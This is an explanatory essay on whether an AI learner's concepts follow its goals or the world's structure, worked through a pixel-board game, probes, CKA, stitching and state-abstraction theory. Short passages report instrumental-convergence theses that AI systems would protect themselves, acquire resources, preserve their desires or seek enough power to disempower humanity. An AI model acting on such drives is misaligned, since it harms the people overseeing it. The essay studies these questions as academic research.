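# Do a Learner's Concepts Follow Its Goals or the Structure of the World?

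## What a learner's concepts are and how two learners' concepts are compared

Every learner, whether a person, an animal or a computer program, meets more detail than it can store or use, so it treats many different situations as alike. A driver, for example, groups lights of many shades, shapes and distances together as red lights. A *concept*, or *abstraction*, is a grouping like this, which keeps some information about a situation and discards the rest.

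Two learners in the same surroundings could in principle group things very differently. Philosophers have long asked whether good groupings come from the learner's purposes or from the structure of the world. Researchers can now also study this question by training artificial learners on chosen goals, looking inside them and comparing what they find. The answer matters for AI safety because it affects whether researchers can expect to find familiar human concepts inside a system whose goals they do not know.

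### A small world and its vocabulary

Most of the technical work uses the terms of reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error from a numerical signal. *Abstractions are not Natural* (Harwood, 2024) describes a small game that can illustrate all these terms. The board is a six-by-six square of pixels, each black or white, with a cursor on one of them. The *agent* is the program that plays. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment. Here it consists of the colour of every pixel and the position of the cursor, so there are about 2.5 trillion states. At each step the agent takes one of five *actions*: it moves the cursor up, down, left or right, or flips the colour of the pixel under it. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions.

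The *transition rule* gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. In Harwood's game, the present state and action fully determine the next state. If a button were faulty and a flip worked only nine times in ten, the rule would include that probability. A learner's *world model* is whatever it encodes about the transition rule, explicitly or implicitly.

*Reward* is the number that training pushes the agent to maximize. Harwood's first agent, A, gets a point for every black pixel in the top half of the board and every white pixel in the bottom half at the end of a very long game. The arithmetic is easier if the reward comes after each flip, so suppose that a flip earns +1 when it makes a pixel the right colour and −1 when it makes it the wrong one.

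The *Q-value* of an action in a given state is the total future reward, discounted for delay, that the agent can expect after taking it. For an agent that acts as well as possible from then on, it obeys the equation

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

where R is the immediate reward, P is the transition rule, the sum runs over possible next states s′, the maximum runs over the next actions a′, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. Take γ = 0.9, and suppose that one pixel, away from the edge, is still wrong and the cursor is on it. Flipping earns 1 now and nothing later, so its Q-value is 1. Moving away earns nothing, moving back earns nothing, and the flip then earns 1 two steps late, so the Q-value of moving is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. On a finished board, flipping the pixel under the cursor costs 1 and flipping it back recovers 1 a step later, for a Q-value of −0.1. An agent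 with the correct Q-values plays perfectly by taking the highest one each time.

In this setting, a concept is a grouping of states. The concept "top half", for example, groups all states with the cursor in the upper three rows. It takes about 5.2 bits to specify which of the 36 pixels the cursor is on, but only one bit to specify which half it is in. Harwood contrasts two programs that play A's game perfectly. One is a lookup table with a separate instruction for each pixel. The other is much shorter because it sorts the pixels into halves and needs only one rule for each half: flip white pixels in the top half and black pixels in the bottom half.

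Harwood then imagines a second agent, B, with the same view of the board, the same moves and the same limit on the length of its program. B scores points for white pixels on the outer rim and black pixels in the inner four-by-four square. The right colour is the same for A and B on 18 pixels and opposite on the other 18. The grouping that would shorten B's program is rim and inner square.

### The main views

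The *natural abstraction hypothesis* holds that the structure of the world leads a wide variety of learners to use the same concepts. Its best-known form comes from Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), which splits it into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, a summary far smaller than the system contains everything relevant to distant parts of the world. For example, a gear consists of a huge number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict the rest of the gearbox. The second claim is that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, and the third is that many kinds of mind learn roughly the same ones. Wentworth called the hypothesis mainly empirical and still to be tested. It does not require every mind to use every natural concept. In the comments under the post, he allowed that islanders near the equator may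 have no concept of snow. He also said that the natural concepts form a roughly discrete set, so two minds with a concept of snow will not have slightly different ones. Later mathematical work describes such concepts as *natural latents*, which are hidden variables that account for the dependence between parts of a system and can be inferred from each part alone.

On the *goal-relative view*, a learner's concepts depend mainly on what it is rewarded for. Harwood states that when two systems share abstractions, the cause is almost entirely some similarity between the systems and not a fact about the world. Earlier, a reader in the same comments on Wentworth's post proposed that concepts depend heavily on the task and gave a rule for how they form. Suppose an action in state s1 brings a reward, and a single action leads to s1 from each of the states s2 to s5. An evolved organism should then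 develop one concept covering s2 to s5, and that concept should resemble its concept of s1 more than its concepts of states many steps away. The *convergent abstraction hypothesis* falls between the two views and predicts shared concepts only where learners have similar data, pressures and design.

*Instrumental convergence* is a thesis about goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently, unless something explicitly counteracted these tendencies. Bostrom (2012) stated the thesis more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate aims because these would improve their chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He avoided Omohundro's word "drive"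 because it suggests a psychological urge, whereas people file tax returns for good instrumental reasons without feeling any urge to do so. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* points out that the thesis covers most goals but not all. A maker of paperclips and a maker of diamonds would both benefit from an efficient way to carry energy, perhaps superconducting cable, but an agent whose goal is to make paperclips without superconductors would have to use something else. The *shared-subgoal argument* adds a further step, that common subgoals also lead capable agents to common concepts.

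### What "having a concept" can mean

Suppose now that A and B are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple numerical units, with the activity of each layer feeding into the next. Whether B has the concept "top half" depends on how much we require of a network before we say it has a concept.

It may require only that the information be *recoverable*, meaning that someone who reads the network's internal activity can work out which half the cursor is in. B very likely meets this requirement, because it needs the cursor's row and column to tell the rim from the inner square, and the row determines the half.

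A stricter reading requires a *distinct variable*, some unit or combination of units that stands for "top half" and little else. Harwood's lookup table has no such variable. It plays A's game without a mistake, and so treats the two halves differently, but it does this through 36 separate instructions. The short program has the variable and behaves in exactly the same way, so behaviour alone cannot show whether the variable exists. Wentworth makes a similar distinction in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. He uses "abstraction" mostly for the structure of the world and "modularity" for the internal structure of a system. He wants the claim that a system's internal organisation comes to mirror the world's abstractions to be substantive, which it could not be if the two were the same by definition.

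The strictest reading requires that the agent *use* the variable, so that changing it and nothing else changes the agent's actions to match. "Top half" can be recovered from both A and B, but only A uses it to decide when to flip. Suppose both networks carry the cursor's row and column in an early layer, and an experimenter overwrites each row number r with 7 − r, so that row 2 becomes row 5. This swaps top and bottom at all 36 positions but never changes whether a pixel counts as part of the rim or the inner square. If the experimenter leaves the signal for the pixel's colour unchanged, A's decision about whether to flip reverses at every position, while B's stays the same.

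A learner can also contain a distinct variable that doesn't affect its behavior. If B had trained on A's reward before its own, it might keep a leftover "top half" unit whose output has no effect on the later layers. Finding that unit would show that B contains the variable, but not that B acts on it.

### Probes

A *probe* is a simple model that a researcher trains to read a given quantity from a network's internal activity. The researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activity of one layer, labels each record with the true answer, fits the probe to some of the records and tests it on the rest. Probes address recoverability, and always relative to the kind of reader. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, work with an exact quantity for this, the usable information that activity Z gives about a variable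 Y:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z)

V is the family of readers, and H_V is the lowest average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, that any of them can reach, first without access to Z and then with it.

The pixel game shows how much the choice of V matters. Let Z be the cursor's row and column, with every position equally likely. A linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the two numbers and apply a smooth threshold, gets the full one bit about which half the cursor is in. It gets nothing about whether the cursor is in the rim or the inner square, because the rim surrounds the square on every side and any tilt of the dividing line loses as much as it gains. A probe that can also use the squared distance from the centre of the board recovers all 0.99 bits of this information, since a circle separates the two regions. So when a probe fails, it may be too weak to extract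 information that Z contains.

Success has its own limit. The probe for "top half" works perfectly on B, whose flips do not depend on the half.

### Centred kernel alignment and nearest neighbours

A probe requires the researcher to name the concept in advance. *Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing neural networks, requires no such choice. It asks whether two networks arrange the same inputs in the same way. The researcher feeds identical inputs to both networks and writes the activity of a layer as a table, X for one network and Y for the other, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. After subtracting each column's average, the researcher computes, in the simplest (linear) version,

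CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Behind the formula is a comparison of two similarity tables, each listing how alike one network's responses are to every pair of inputs. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between these tables after centring. It runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a network's activity or multiplying all of it by one number leaves the score unchanged.

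A small example has four inputs: the cursor on the top rim, in the top of the inner square, on the bottom rim, and in the bottom of the inner square. One network has a single unit for which half the cursor is in, with activity (1, 1, −1, −1). Another has a single unit for whether the cursor is in the inner square, with activity (−1, 1, −1, 1). The products of the two units' activities add up to −1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, so the networks' CKA is 0. A third network has both units, and its CKA with the first network is 16 / (4 × √32), or about 0.71.

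Tripling the strength of the third network's inner-square unit lowers the score to 0.11, although the half is exactly as readable as before. Reducing the unit to a tenth of its original strength raises the score above 0.999, although the third network still carries a distinction that the half-only network lacks. CKA thus compares the most prominent distinctions in two networks, and does not test whether any particular concept is recoverable, distinct or in use.

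Kornblith and colleagues chose this sensitivity to strength deliberately. They showed that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear change, including the stretching of single directions, cannot tell networks apart once they have at least as many units as there are inputs. They also found that the strongest directions of activity are similar across networks trained from different random settings. CKA could match the corresponding layers of such networks where earlier measures failed. The score also depends on a network's design. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared recurrent networks, which carry information forward from step to step, on three tasks and found that differences in CKA clustered by architecture. A low score between two agents with different rewards is therefore hard to interpret without also comparing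 two agents that have different designs but the same reward.

*Nearest-neighbour overlap* compares only the local arrangement of inputs. For each input, the researcher lists the k other inputs to which one network responds most similarly, does the same for the second network, and compares the lists. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) gives a common version, which divides the number of inputs on both lists by the number on at least one and averages the result over all inputs. If the networks share six of ten neighbours for an input, the two lists contain fourteen different inputs in total, and the score for that input is 6/14, or 0.43. Dividing by k instead would give 0.6, so scores from different studies are not always comparable.

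Like CKA, the overlap depends on how prominent each feature is as well as on which features are represented. Suppose two networks both have a unit for the half and a unit for the inner square, but the half is three times stronger in the first and the inner square is three times stronger in the second. The nearest neighbour of "top of the inner square" is then "top rim" in the first network and "bottom of the inner square" in the second. With k = 1, the overlap is zero for all four inputs, and the CKA is 0.22, even though the two networks carry identical information and a linear probe would read both facts perfectly from either.

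### Stitching

*Stitching* tests whether one network's late layers can use another network's internal activity. The researcher joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of a second with a small connecting layer, trains only that layer, and measures how well the stitched network performs the second network's task. Geometry matters less in this test because, as *KLAS* (2026) explains, a stitched network can do well when the first network's layers contain enough information for the task, even if the two networks arrange their inputs differently.

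Successful stitching in one direction is not enough to show that two representations are the same. Almudévar and Ortega define two representations as functionally similar for a task when neither contains information about the correct answer that the other lacks. They prove that, with ideal readers and connections, this holds exactly when stitching works perfectly in both directions. A layer's input can always be stitched into its output, because the layer itself can serve as the connection. The reverse usually fails because the layer has discarded information. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) also describes how tests in one direction can hide real differences. Almudévar and Ortega therefore divide the stitched network's accuracy by the receiving network's own accuracy, do this in both directions, and keep the lower figure.

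Their definition assumes a single task, but agents with different rewards have no task in common. The experimenter has to pick one, or test each direction on the receiving agent's own task. Suppose A's early layers pass on only which half a position is in, and B's pass on only whether it is on the rim or in the inner square. B's late layers, fed by A, can do no better than guess "rim" every time, which is right at 20 of 36 positions, or 56%. A's late layers, fed by B, are right half the time. The score is 0.5, which here is the level of pure guessing. If both agents instead kept the full row and column in their early layers, a flexible enough connection would work perfectly in both directions, and the score would be 1. The rewards are the same in both cases, but the agents have discarded different amounts of information by the layer where the researcher makes the cut, so a stitching result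 always applies to a particular layer.

Stitching mainly tests recoverability, and the test is demanding because the late layers of a working network must be able to use what is recovered. Success shows that the source network holds what the receiving network needs, but not that the source network itself uses it. Almudévar and Ortega also prove that networks that are similar on a fine task are similar on coarser versions of it. Two networks that match on the cursor's exact position must match on which half it is in, but two that match on the half may still differ in everything else they retain, because each can discard different details that the task does not need. Klabunde and colleagues add that two networks' outputs may agree closely only because the test inputs were easy, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to reveal differences.

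To compare two learners for concepts in use, a researcher has to intervene, as with the reversed row numbers. The researcher finds a candidate variable in each network, perhaps with a probe, changes it in both, and checks whether the learners' actions shift in the same way. This needs some care when the rewards differ, because one concept can rightly lead to opposite actions. An agent C with A's reward reversed, white on top and black below, would flip exactly where A does not. The row swap would reverse whether each agent flips at every position, and it is sensible to conclude that A and C share the concept "top half" but use it for opposite goals.

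## Imagined agents and the argument from shared subgoals

The pixel game in *Abstractions are not Natural* is the last step of an argument by elimination. Harwood starts from the natural abstraction hypothesis and asks which differences between two learners could explain a failure to share concepts without counting against the hypothesis. A learner with a black-and-white camera will have no concept of blue. A member of an isolated island tribe who has never encountered a laptop has no concept of one. A tarantula can't acquire the concept "Bulgaria", even if exposed to many lectures on Bulgarian history, because its nervous system is too limited. In each case, a defender of the hypothesis can answer that the learners were too different. Agents A and B are meant to rule out that answer because they differ only in reward.

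Harwood expects A to form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B to form "outer rim" and "inner square", because each pair shortens one agent's program but not the other's. He bases this prediction on a thought experiment and did not train either agent. He concludes that defenders can save the hypothesis by restricting it to learners with similar senses, surroundings, constraints and rewards, but that this brings it close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

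The target on this board could be any of 2³⁶ black-and-white pictures. A picture and its negative sort the pixels into the same two groups, so there are 2³⁵ possible groupings, about 34 billion. The reward determines which one the agent needs, and each grouping is needed for two possible rewards. If we only count rewards, "top half" is no more useful than a random scatter of pixels. The limit on program length distinguishes them. A random scatter usually has no description much shorter than a list of its pixels, so an agent with a short program could not play perfectly for most of the 34 billion. Halves and rims have short descriptions because the board has rows and columns. Harwood's concepts therefore depend on the layout of the board as well as on the rewards. The two short programs differ in one grouping, but both keep track of the cursor's position, the colour under it and where each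 move leads.

### Subsets of a common stock

A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis, replying under Harwood's post, agreed that A and B might well differ but denied that this refutes the hypothesis. On this account, capable agents with different rewards should still converge, provided the rewards require fairly general abilities and the agents acquire them. Finding that such agents did not converge would be one of the clearest ways to prove the hypothesis wrong. Narrow agents use only some of the natural concepts, and those with different rewards may use different ones. But the hypothesis still predicts that all narrow agents draw on one discrete set of concepts, rather than a continuum of slightly different groupings.

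The same commenter explained why capable agents should end up with this set. An agent can reason correctly about every low-level detail, but this takes a lot of computation. Using a grouping that doesn't match the world may take less, but it leads to wrong predictions and poor actions. The commenter argued that an agent has to use the natural concepts to reason both correctly and efficiently. Avoiding them would take something like exponentially more computation or data, for example to simulate the agent's surroundings at the level of quantum physics.

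This argument barely applies to the pixel board, because no pixel affects any other and each keeps its colour until the cursor flips it. An agent can therefore predict the whole board perfectly without grouping anything, and no grouping is more accurate than another. The game is good evidence that reward can determine which of several equally accurate groupings an agent uses, but it is weak evidence about worlds where most groupings give bad predictions.

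Another commenter changed the game by putting A and B on the same board. Suppose A has just painted a pixel in the top half black. If the pixel is on the rim, B will want to turn it white again, and if it is in the inner square, B will leave it alone. Ten of the 18 pixels in the top half are on the rim. If A knows only which half a pixel is in, its best guess is that B will always turn the pixel white, and it will be right 56% of the time. If A also has the concept "outer rim", it will be right every time. So A has a use for B's concepts, although its own reward has not changed.

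The commenter correctly called this a clean counterexample to Harwood's claim that similar concepts require similar rewards. But it works by making B's reward part of A's surroundings. The commenter accepted this and noted that whether "outer rim" counts as natural depends on whether "nature" means the bare board or the board with B playing on it. A also has a reason to learn the concept only because B's moves affect A's score. If A collected its points before B moved, it would gain nothing by predicting B.

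### One particle in a gas

A gas in a closed box is a better test, because some summaries of it predict far better than others. *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (Soto, 2024) is a conversation between Soto and Wentworth about whether pressure is a natural concept for every agent or only for agents that care about large-scale things. The gas has an enormous number of possible exact arrangements, and pressure groups them by how hard the gas pushes on the walls. Soto imagined an agent that cares only about where one particular particle is, and so would like to group the arrangements by that particle's position. At any given pressure the particle could be anywhere in the box, so Soto concluded that tracking pressure would not help this agent.

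Wentworth replied that the agent cannot freely choose what to track. It has to predict the particle's later position from what it can observe now, and the gas moves chaotically, so every collision multiplies the agent's initial error. If, for illustration, each collision made the error 100 times larger, an agent that began with an error of one part in 10²⁰ would lose the particle completely after ten collisions, which take a few billionths of a second in ordinary air.

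The information that survives is about quantities that collisions cannot change. In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth lists them as the total energy, the number of particles and the volume of the box. Any real observer, whether a human, an alien or a superintelligence, starts with some error, so after a short time it can use only these quantities to predict the gas. The agent that cares about one particle has to rely on them too, and its best forecast is that the particle is equally likely to be anywhere in the box.

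That forecast uses only the size and shape of the box, so strictly speaking, Soto was right that this agent has no use for pressure. Wentworth's position allows for this, because he granted that an agent can discard more information than the physics forces it to. His extreme example is an agent that cares only about the tenth binary digit of the particle's position. Nobody can predict that digit better than chance, so the agent needs no concepts about the gas. An agent's reward can lead it to ignore items on the list, but no agent can find a different summary that predicts the later gas better.

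Wentworth's answer depends on the observer's senses, and he agreed when Soto pointed this out. Pressure, volume and temperature are a good summary because they keep nearly everything the observer can distinguish that bears on the future. An observer with different senses can make different distinctions, and may need a different summary. The answer also depends on the delay. During the first few collisions, an observer with precise enough instruments could follow the particle itself, and would need to know about the particles nearby. An agent rewarded within that time would benefit from concepts that are useless a moment later.

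Soto then asked why Wentworth was not worried that an AI system might develop a goal about some molecular pattern and that its concepts might change to suit it. Wentworth answered that some goals favour general intelligence, which involves keeping track of many natural concepts and picking up others when they are needed. Soto restated this in terms of the senses, and Wentworth agreed. People cannot see infrared light, but they can build thermal cameras. Two agents that both keep extending what they can detect should end up able to make much the same distinctions, and the senses and goals they began with should matter less and less. Soto found this reasonable but wanted more quantitative arguments, which the conversation did not supply.

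### From shared subgoals to shared concepts

Agents with different goals would both build thermal cameras only if both had a use for them. Wentworth's example of a goal that calls for such general abilities is winning a board game or video game in which players don't learn the win condition until late. Early on, they can still gather resources, information and general-purpose tools, which will probably help whatever the win condition turns out to be. Suppose there are five equally likely win conditions. A specialised tool is worth 10 points under one of them and nothing under the others, while a general tool is worth 4 points under any. Before the win condition is announced, the specialised tool is worth 2 points on average and the general one 4, so every player should take the general tool. A player who knew the condition from the start would take the specialised tool that fits it.

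The pixel game can work in the same way. Suppose an agent finds out only near the end whether it will score by A's rule or by B's. It can start before then because the two rules agree on half the board. Both reward black in the eight pixels at the top of the inner square and white in the ten pixels of the bottom rim. The agent needs both divisions of the board to find those 18 pixels by rule, so it will have the same concepts by the time it learns its reward, whichever rule applies. Harwood's agents know their rewards from the start, so they don't have this reason to form the same concepts.

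Wentworth links the example to his Gooder Regulator theorem, which concerns what an agent should remember before it knows its task. He claims only that some goals in some environments have this form. A commenter under Harwood's post made a broader claim, that the world has a small number of "levers" that control much of what happens in the long run, and that beings with long-term goals will all want to control them. Written out in full, the shared-subgoal argument has four premises:

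1. The same subgoals are useful for many different final goals.
2. Capable agents will pursue those subgoals, and far enough that they have to predict and control the same parts of the world.
3. Only one set of concepts lets an agent do this both cheaply and correctly.
4. An agent that lacks one of these concepts can learn it when the need arises.

The conclusion is that capable agents with different final goals will have mostly the same concepts, or could soon acquire them.

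In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow used decision theory to examine agents whose basic desires are random. He found that such agents lean towards certain kinds of choice, including choices that leave less to chance and choices that preserve their present desires. This gives some support to the premise that the same subgoals are useful for many goals, but two agents that both try to leave little to chance could still have to learn about quite different things to do so. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of the language model OLMo-3, takes from Gallow the point that agents with different goals may pursue different intermediate strategies, and treats instrumental convergence as holding under some conditions.

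In the comments under his post, Soto argued that a concept cannot be natural just because it is useful for many goals, since one can always invent just as many goals for which some other concept is useful. On the pixel board, for example, each of the 34 billion groupings has exactly two rewards. To say that a subgoal or a concept serves most goals, we need some view about which goals are likely. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) tries to define convergent subgoals while assuming as little as possible about this, beyond the agent having some non-trivial goal. It defines an agent's instrumental goals by which branches the agent would choose in a tree of future decisions. Even if this approach succeeded completely, it would show only that agents make similar choices. It would not show that they have similar concepts, because a lookup table can make the same choices as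 a program that uses many concepts.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that instrumental convergence, as usually defined, means only that certain subgoals are useful. That agents will pursue them is a further claim, and that they will pursue them to any particular degree is another. The paper is about whether AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity, but the degree of pursuit also affects which concepts an agent needs. An agent that needs a little electricity can get by knowing the price per unit, while one that wants as much as possible will have to learn about fuels, turbines and conductors.

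A commenter on Soto's exchange took this objection furthest. All generally intelligent agents may have the same *potential* subgoals, but they will learn the same concepts only if their *actual* subgoals also match. The commenter thought the gas example hides this problem because a gas has just one useful level of description. Most real situations may have a huge number of equally valid natural concepts at many levels of detail, and an agent with limited resources will learn the tiny fraction that helps with its own goals.

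Ariel Cheng took a mixed view of this question in an online discussion of two superintelligent systems with different goals. Neither system would work out every law of the world they share, and their goals would affect which laws each found. But some laws would be worth finding for almost any goal, because systems pursuing many different goals would face the same few bottlenecks, such as limited resources. Cheng expected that learning to predict those parts of the world well would give the two systems similar concepts, but said of this last step, "I'm not sure why I buy it." That step is the argument's third premise, and it needs a separate defence.

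Critics question whether only one set of concepts is both efficient and correct. They argue that even the physics of gases involves choices by the observer. The entropy of a gas measures how many exact arrangements are compatible with its large-scale state. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so a physicist has to divide the possibilities into cells to count arrangements, and classical physics does not fix the size of the cells. If the physicist includes every detail, the entropy of an isolated gas never changes. It grows only when the physicist ignores detail below some scale. On this view, concepts that look like features of the gas partly reflect the physicist's chosen level of description.

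The objection has little effect on Wentworth's own list. For a fixed amount of gas, changing the cell size only adds a constant to the entropy, and it doesn't change the energy, the number of particles or the volume. The choice of time scale is more of a problem. When the wall is removed between gas in the left half of a box and a vacuum in the right, anyone predicting the gas briefly needs to know the density on each side. Once the gas has settled, the overall density is enough. Before that, finer divisions of the box matter for shorter times. Each of these summaries is correct and uses no more information than its purpose requires, and the observer didn't invent any of them. But there are a great many, with no sharp boundaries between them, which is a problem for the claim that natural concepts form a discrete set. Two agents whose rewards arrive after different delays could end up using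 different summaries.

**Can an agent learn the rest later?** Wentworth told Soto that people keep track of only a few of the natural concepts around them, but could learn basically any of the others if they needed to. Even if an AI system had a goal about "molecular squiggles", he thought he could probably understand the concept once he paid attention to it. The commenter on potential subgoals replied that new concepts often build on others that the learner does not have. The learner would have to acquire many layers of earlier concepts first, which an agent with limited time and memory may not be able to do. Harwood's post gives a similar example of an agent that might never arrive at general relativity, because it lives before anyone has developed the mathematics or because Newton's theory is good enough for everything it wants to do.

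The commenter also separated two tasks that Wentworth had treated together. An agent that studies the world for its own purposes can use them to judge what matters, but one that studies another agent's concepts does not know which of a vast range of possible purposes they serve. Harwood makes a similar point about honeybees, which dance to tell each other where nectar is. People can learn to read the dance, but it took years of study by researchers who cared about bees. He objects to calling this convergence when one side has to deliberately learn the other's concepts. The fourth premise may well be true of very capable agents, but it supports a claim about what they could learn, while a researcher who looks inside a network wants to know what it has already learned.

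Even if all four premises hold, the argument covers only the concepts that serve shared subgoals. A final goal may need concepts of its own. A commenter under Soto's post gave the example of "kosher animal", which hardly anyone would think of without the religious law behind it. The same commenter gave two reasons why human goals might be easier to share than this example suggests. First, natural selection shaped people's most basic goals around survival and reproduction, so natural concepts may be enough to describe them. Second, an AI system that has to predict people's behaviour closely will learn "kosher" whatever its own goals are. Neither reason helps people understand an AI system's unusual final goal.

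Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, expects the match to vary with the kind of concept. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth wrote that most of the disagreements he knew of between them came down to natural abstraction, and he gave Yudkowsky's side about a 10–20% chance of being right. Yudkowsky said in a comment that it would not surprise him to find a recognisable concept of electrons inside an AI system. He expected a poorer match for concepts about possible actions, and the poorest for concepts that refer to the system's own workings. "Easy to understand", for example, may have no counterpart in a system that has nothing like effort. Wentworth later replied that a system might still learn the human concept in order to predict humans, but would use it very differently from people. A and B have the same design, which largely removes the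 differences in their own workings, but they still differ over actions because their rewards make different actions worthwhile.

### Convergent evolution as a model

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, makes a weaker claim than Wentworth's and models it on biology. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have very different ancestors but similar bodies, because all of them had to move through water quickly and efficiently. Their shared shape depends on having a backbone, which evolved only once, as well as on the physics of water. Squid and octopuses hunt in the same seas without a backbone and look nothing like sharks. The essay predicts that learners will similarly converge on the same concepts when they have similar data, face similar pressures and try to do similar things, provided that only a limited number of solutions work.

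Some of these pressures are nearly universal. Computation always uses energy, so almost any learner gains from a shorter description. An exact physical description of an apple would contain about 10²⁵ variables, but its position, its momentum and a few other numbers are often enough. The essay therefore predicts that nearly every system that models the world will have a concept of a physical object. On this view, aliens would have arithmetic and geometry too. If they were about our size and lived in similar surroundings, they would probably also have categories like "liquid", "container" and "tool", and if they learned from human data they would have "chair", "money" and "promise". Other concepts depend on the learner's design. Image classifiers, for example, label ordinary photographs as people do, but tiny, carefully chosen changes to a picture of an apple can make a standard classifier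 label it a toaster.

Natural and convergent abstraction both predict that similar systems will share concepts. The essay argues that finding a shared concept therefore cannot show that the concept belongs to the structure of the world, because the learners' similarities could equally explain it. The essay accepts Wentworth's mathematics as an account of one source of convergence, cases where the world itself provides a stable summary, and leaves open which concepts a given learner will use and whether it would still use them if its design, objective or training pressure changed.

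One reader replied that learners converge because of the pressures to predict well and to use little time and memory, which practically every learner faces. If convergence required learners to share more than these pressures, the reader said, the claim would no longer be strong enough to be interesting. A second reply was that the two hypotheses may not differ at all. On this view, the repeated evolution of wings and the physical laws that make flight possible are parts of the same phenomenon, because wings would not have evolved convergently without those laws.

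The essay and the first reply still have a real disagreement about two agents that differ only in reward. The essay includes similar aims among its conditions for shared concepts, whereas the reply requires only prediction and economy. The pixel game suggests that economy does not lead such agents to the same concepts. A and B are under the same pressure to keep their programs short, and that pressure is why A drops the rim and B drops the halves. Economy makes a learner discard whatever it doesn't need, which depends on its reward. Pressure to predict pushes agents toward the same concepts, but only if it covers everything they observe. An agent that learns from reward alone gains nothing by predicting events that never affect its score.

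### What each view predicts

All the views accept that A and B will use different concepts when each has one narrow task, so an experiment that confirmed this would not show which view is right. The views differ about what happens as the agents improve. An agent can improve by having a larger network for the same task or by learning a wider range of tasks, and these need to be tested separately. It also matters whether the two agents' tasks overlap, because every view predicts similar concepts if researchers give both agents the same thousand tasks. The informative comparison is between agents that each have many tasks but share none, with everything except the rewards kept the same.

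- **The goal-relative view** predicts that the agents' concepts will overlap only as much as their tasks call for the same groupings. A larger network working on the same task should not bring them closer, and it may remove the need for concepts altogether, because an agent with plenty of memory can afford a lookup table.
- **The natural abstraction hypothesis** predicts that the overlap will grow as each agent's tasks become broader, even though the agents have no task in common. Extra capacity on a narrow task is not enough. Where the agents still differ, one should have a concept that the other lacks, and they should seldom have slightly different versions of the same concept.
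- **The shared-subgoal argument** predicts that the overlap will appear first in concepts to do with resources, information and general-purpose tools. Concepts specific to each final reward should stay separate. If the tasks never make it worth gathering resources or information, the agents should not converge.
- **The convergent abstraction hypothesis** predicts growing overlap if the broader tasks put similar pressures on both agents. It also predicts that the agreement may be fragile, and that a new design or strong optimization could break it.

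One commenter on the *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* expected a wider range to have the opposite effect. In their view, systems that learn only chess should share many concepts because the game is constrained. Players can break down a strategy game like *Age of Empires* in many ways, so the concepts a system forms there should depend more on the order in which it happens to learn things.

The views also differ on how small changes in reward affect concepts. Alex Altair, whose conversations with Harwood prompted the pixel game, suggested that a small change to an agent's reward might change its concepts only slightly, and that a large change in concepts might require an exponentially different reward. If natural concepts form a discrete set, concepts should also jump suddenly. The targets of A and B differ on 18 pixels, so a researcher could turn one into the other one pixel at a time,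 training a new agent at each step. If the concepts are discrete, the early agents should keep "top half" and add a growing list of exceptions, until "outer rim" becomes the shorter rule and replaces it. Otherwise, the agents' groupings should shift a little at every step.

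## What a single reward lets a learner ignore

Harwood used a thought experiment to argue that an agent drops the distinctions its reward does not require. With reinforcement-learning theory, we can work out exactly which distinctions an agent can drop and still earn as much reward as possible. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) gives the standard classification. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a world, such as the pixel game, described by states, actions, a transition rule, a reward and a discount.

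### Groupings that preserve less and less

A game has six rooms, each with a green button and a red one. Pressing any button ends the game, except the green one in room 3. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Room | Green button | Red button | Q-value of green | Q-value of red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pays 9 | pays 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 (same as room 1, with a picture on the wall) | pays 9 | pays 0 | 9 | 0 |
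| 3 | pays 0, leads to room 6 | pays 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | pays 9 | pays 5 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | pays 2 | pays 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | pays 10 | pays 0 | 10 | 0 |

The strictest grouping in the classification preserves the transition rule and the reward. It puts two states s and t together only if, for every action a and every group C,

R(s, a) = R(t, a) and Σ P(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | t, a)

where both sums run over the states s′ in C. Each action must pay the same in both states and lead to the same groups with the same probabilities. This merges rooms 1 and 2 and leaves five groups. Even this grouping depends on the reward, because it can ignore the picture only if the picture never affects what the agent earns.

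A grouping that preserves optimal Q-values also merges room 3 with rooms 1 and 2. Ten points one step later are worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 now, so the agent can ignore whether the points come at once or after a visit to room 6. If a grouping has to preserve only the best action and its value, room 4 can join them, because it no longer matters how many points the red button gives. A grouping that preserves only the best action puts all six rooms together, and the agent then knows only that it should press green. The number of groups has fallen from five to four, then three, then one.

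Li and colleagues also include a grouping that preserves the Q-values of every policy, good or bad. This grouping separates room 3 from room 1, because an agent that always presses red in room 6 gains nothing by going there.

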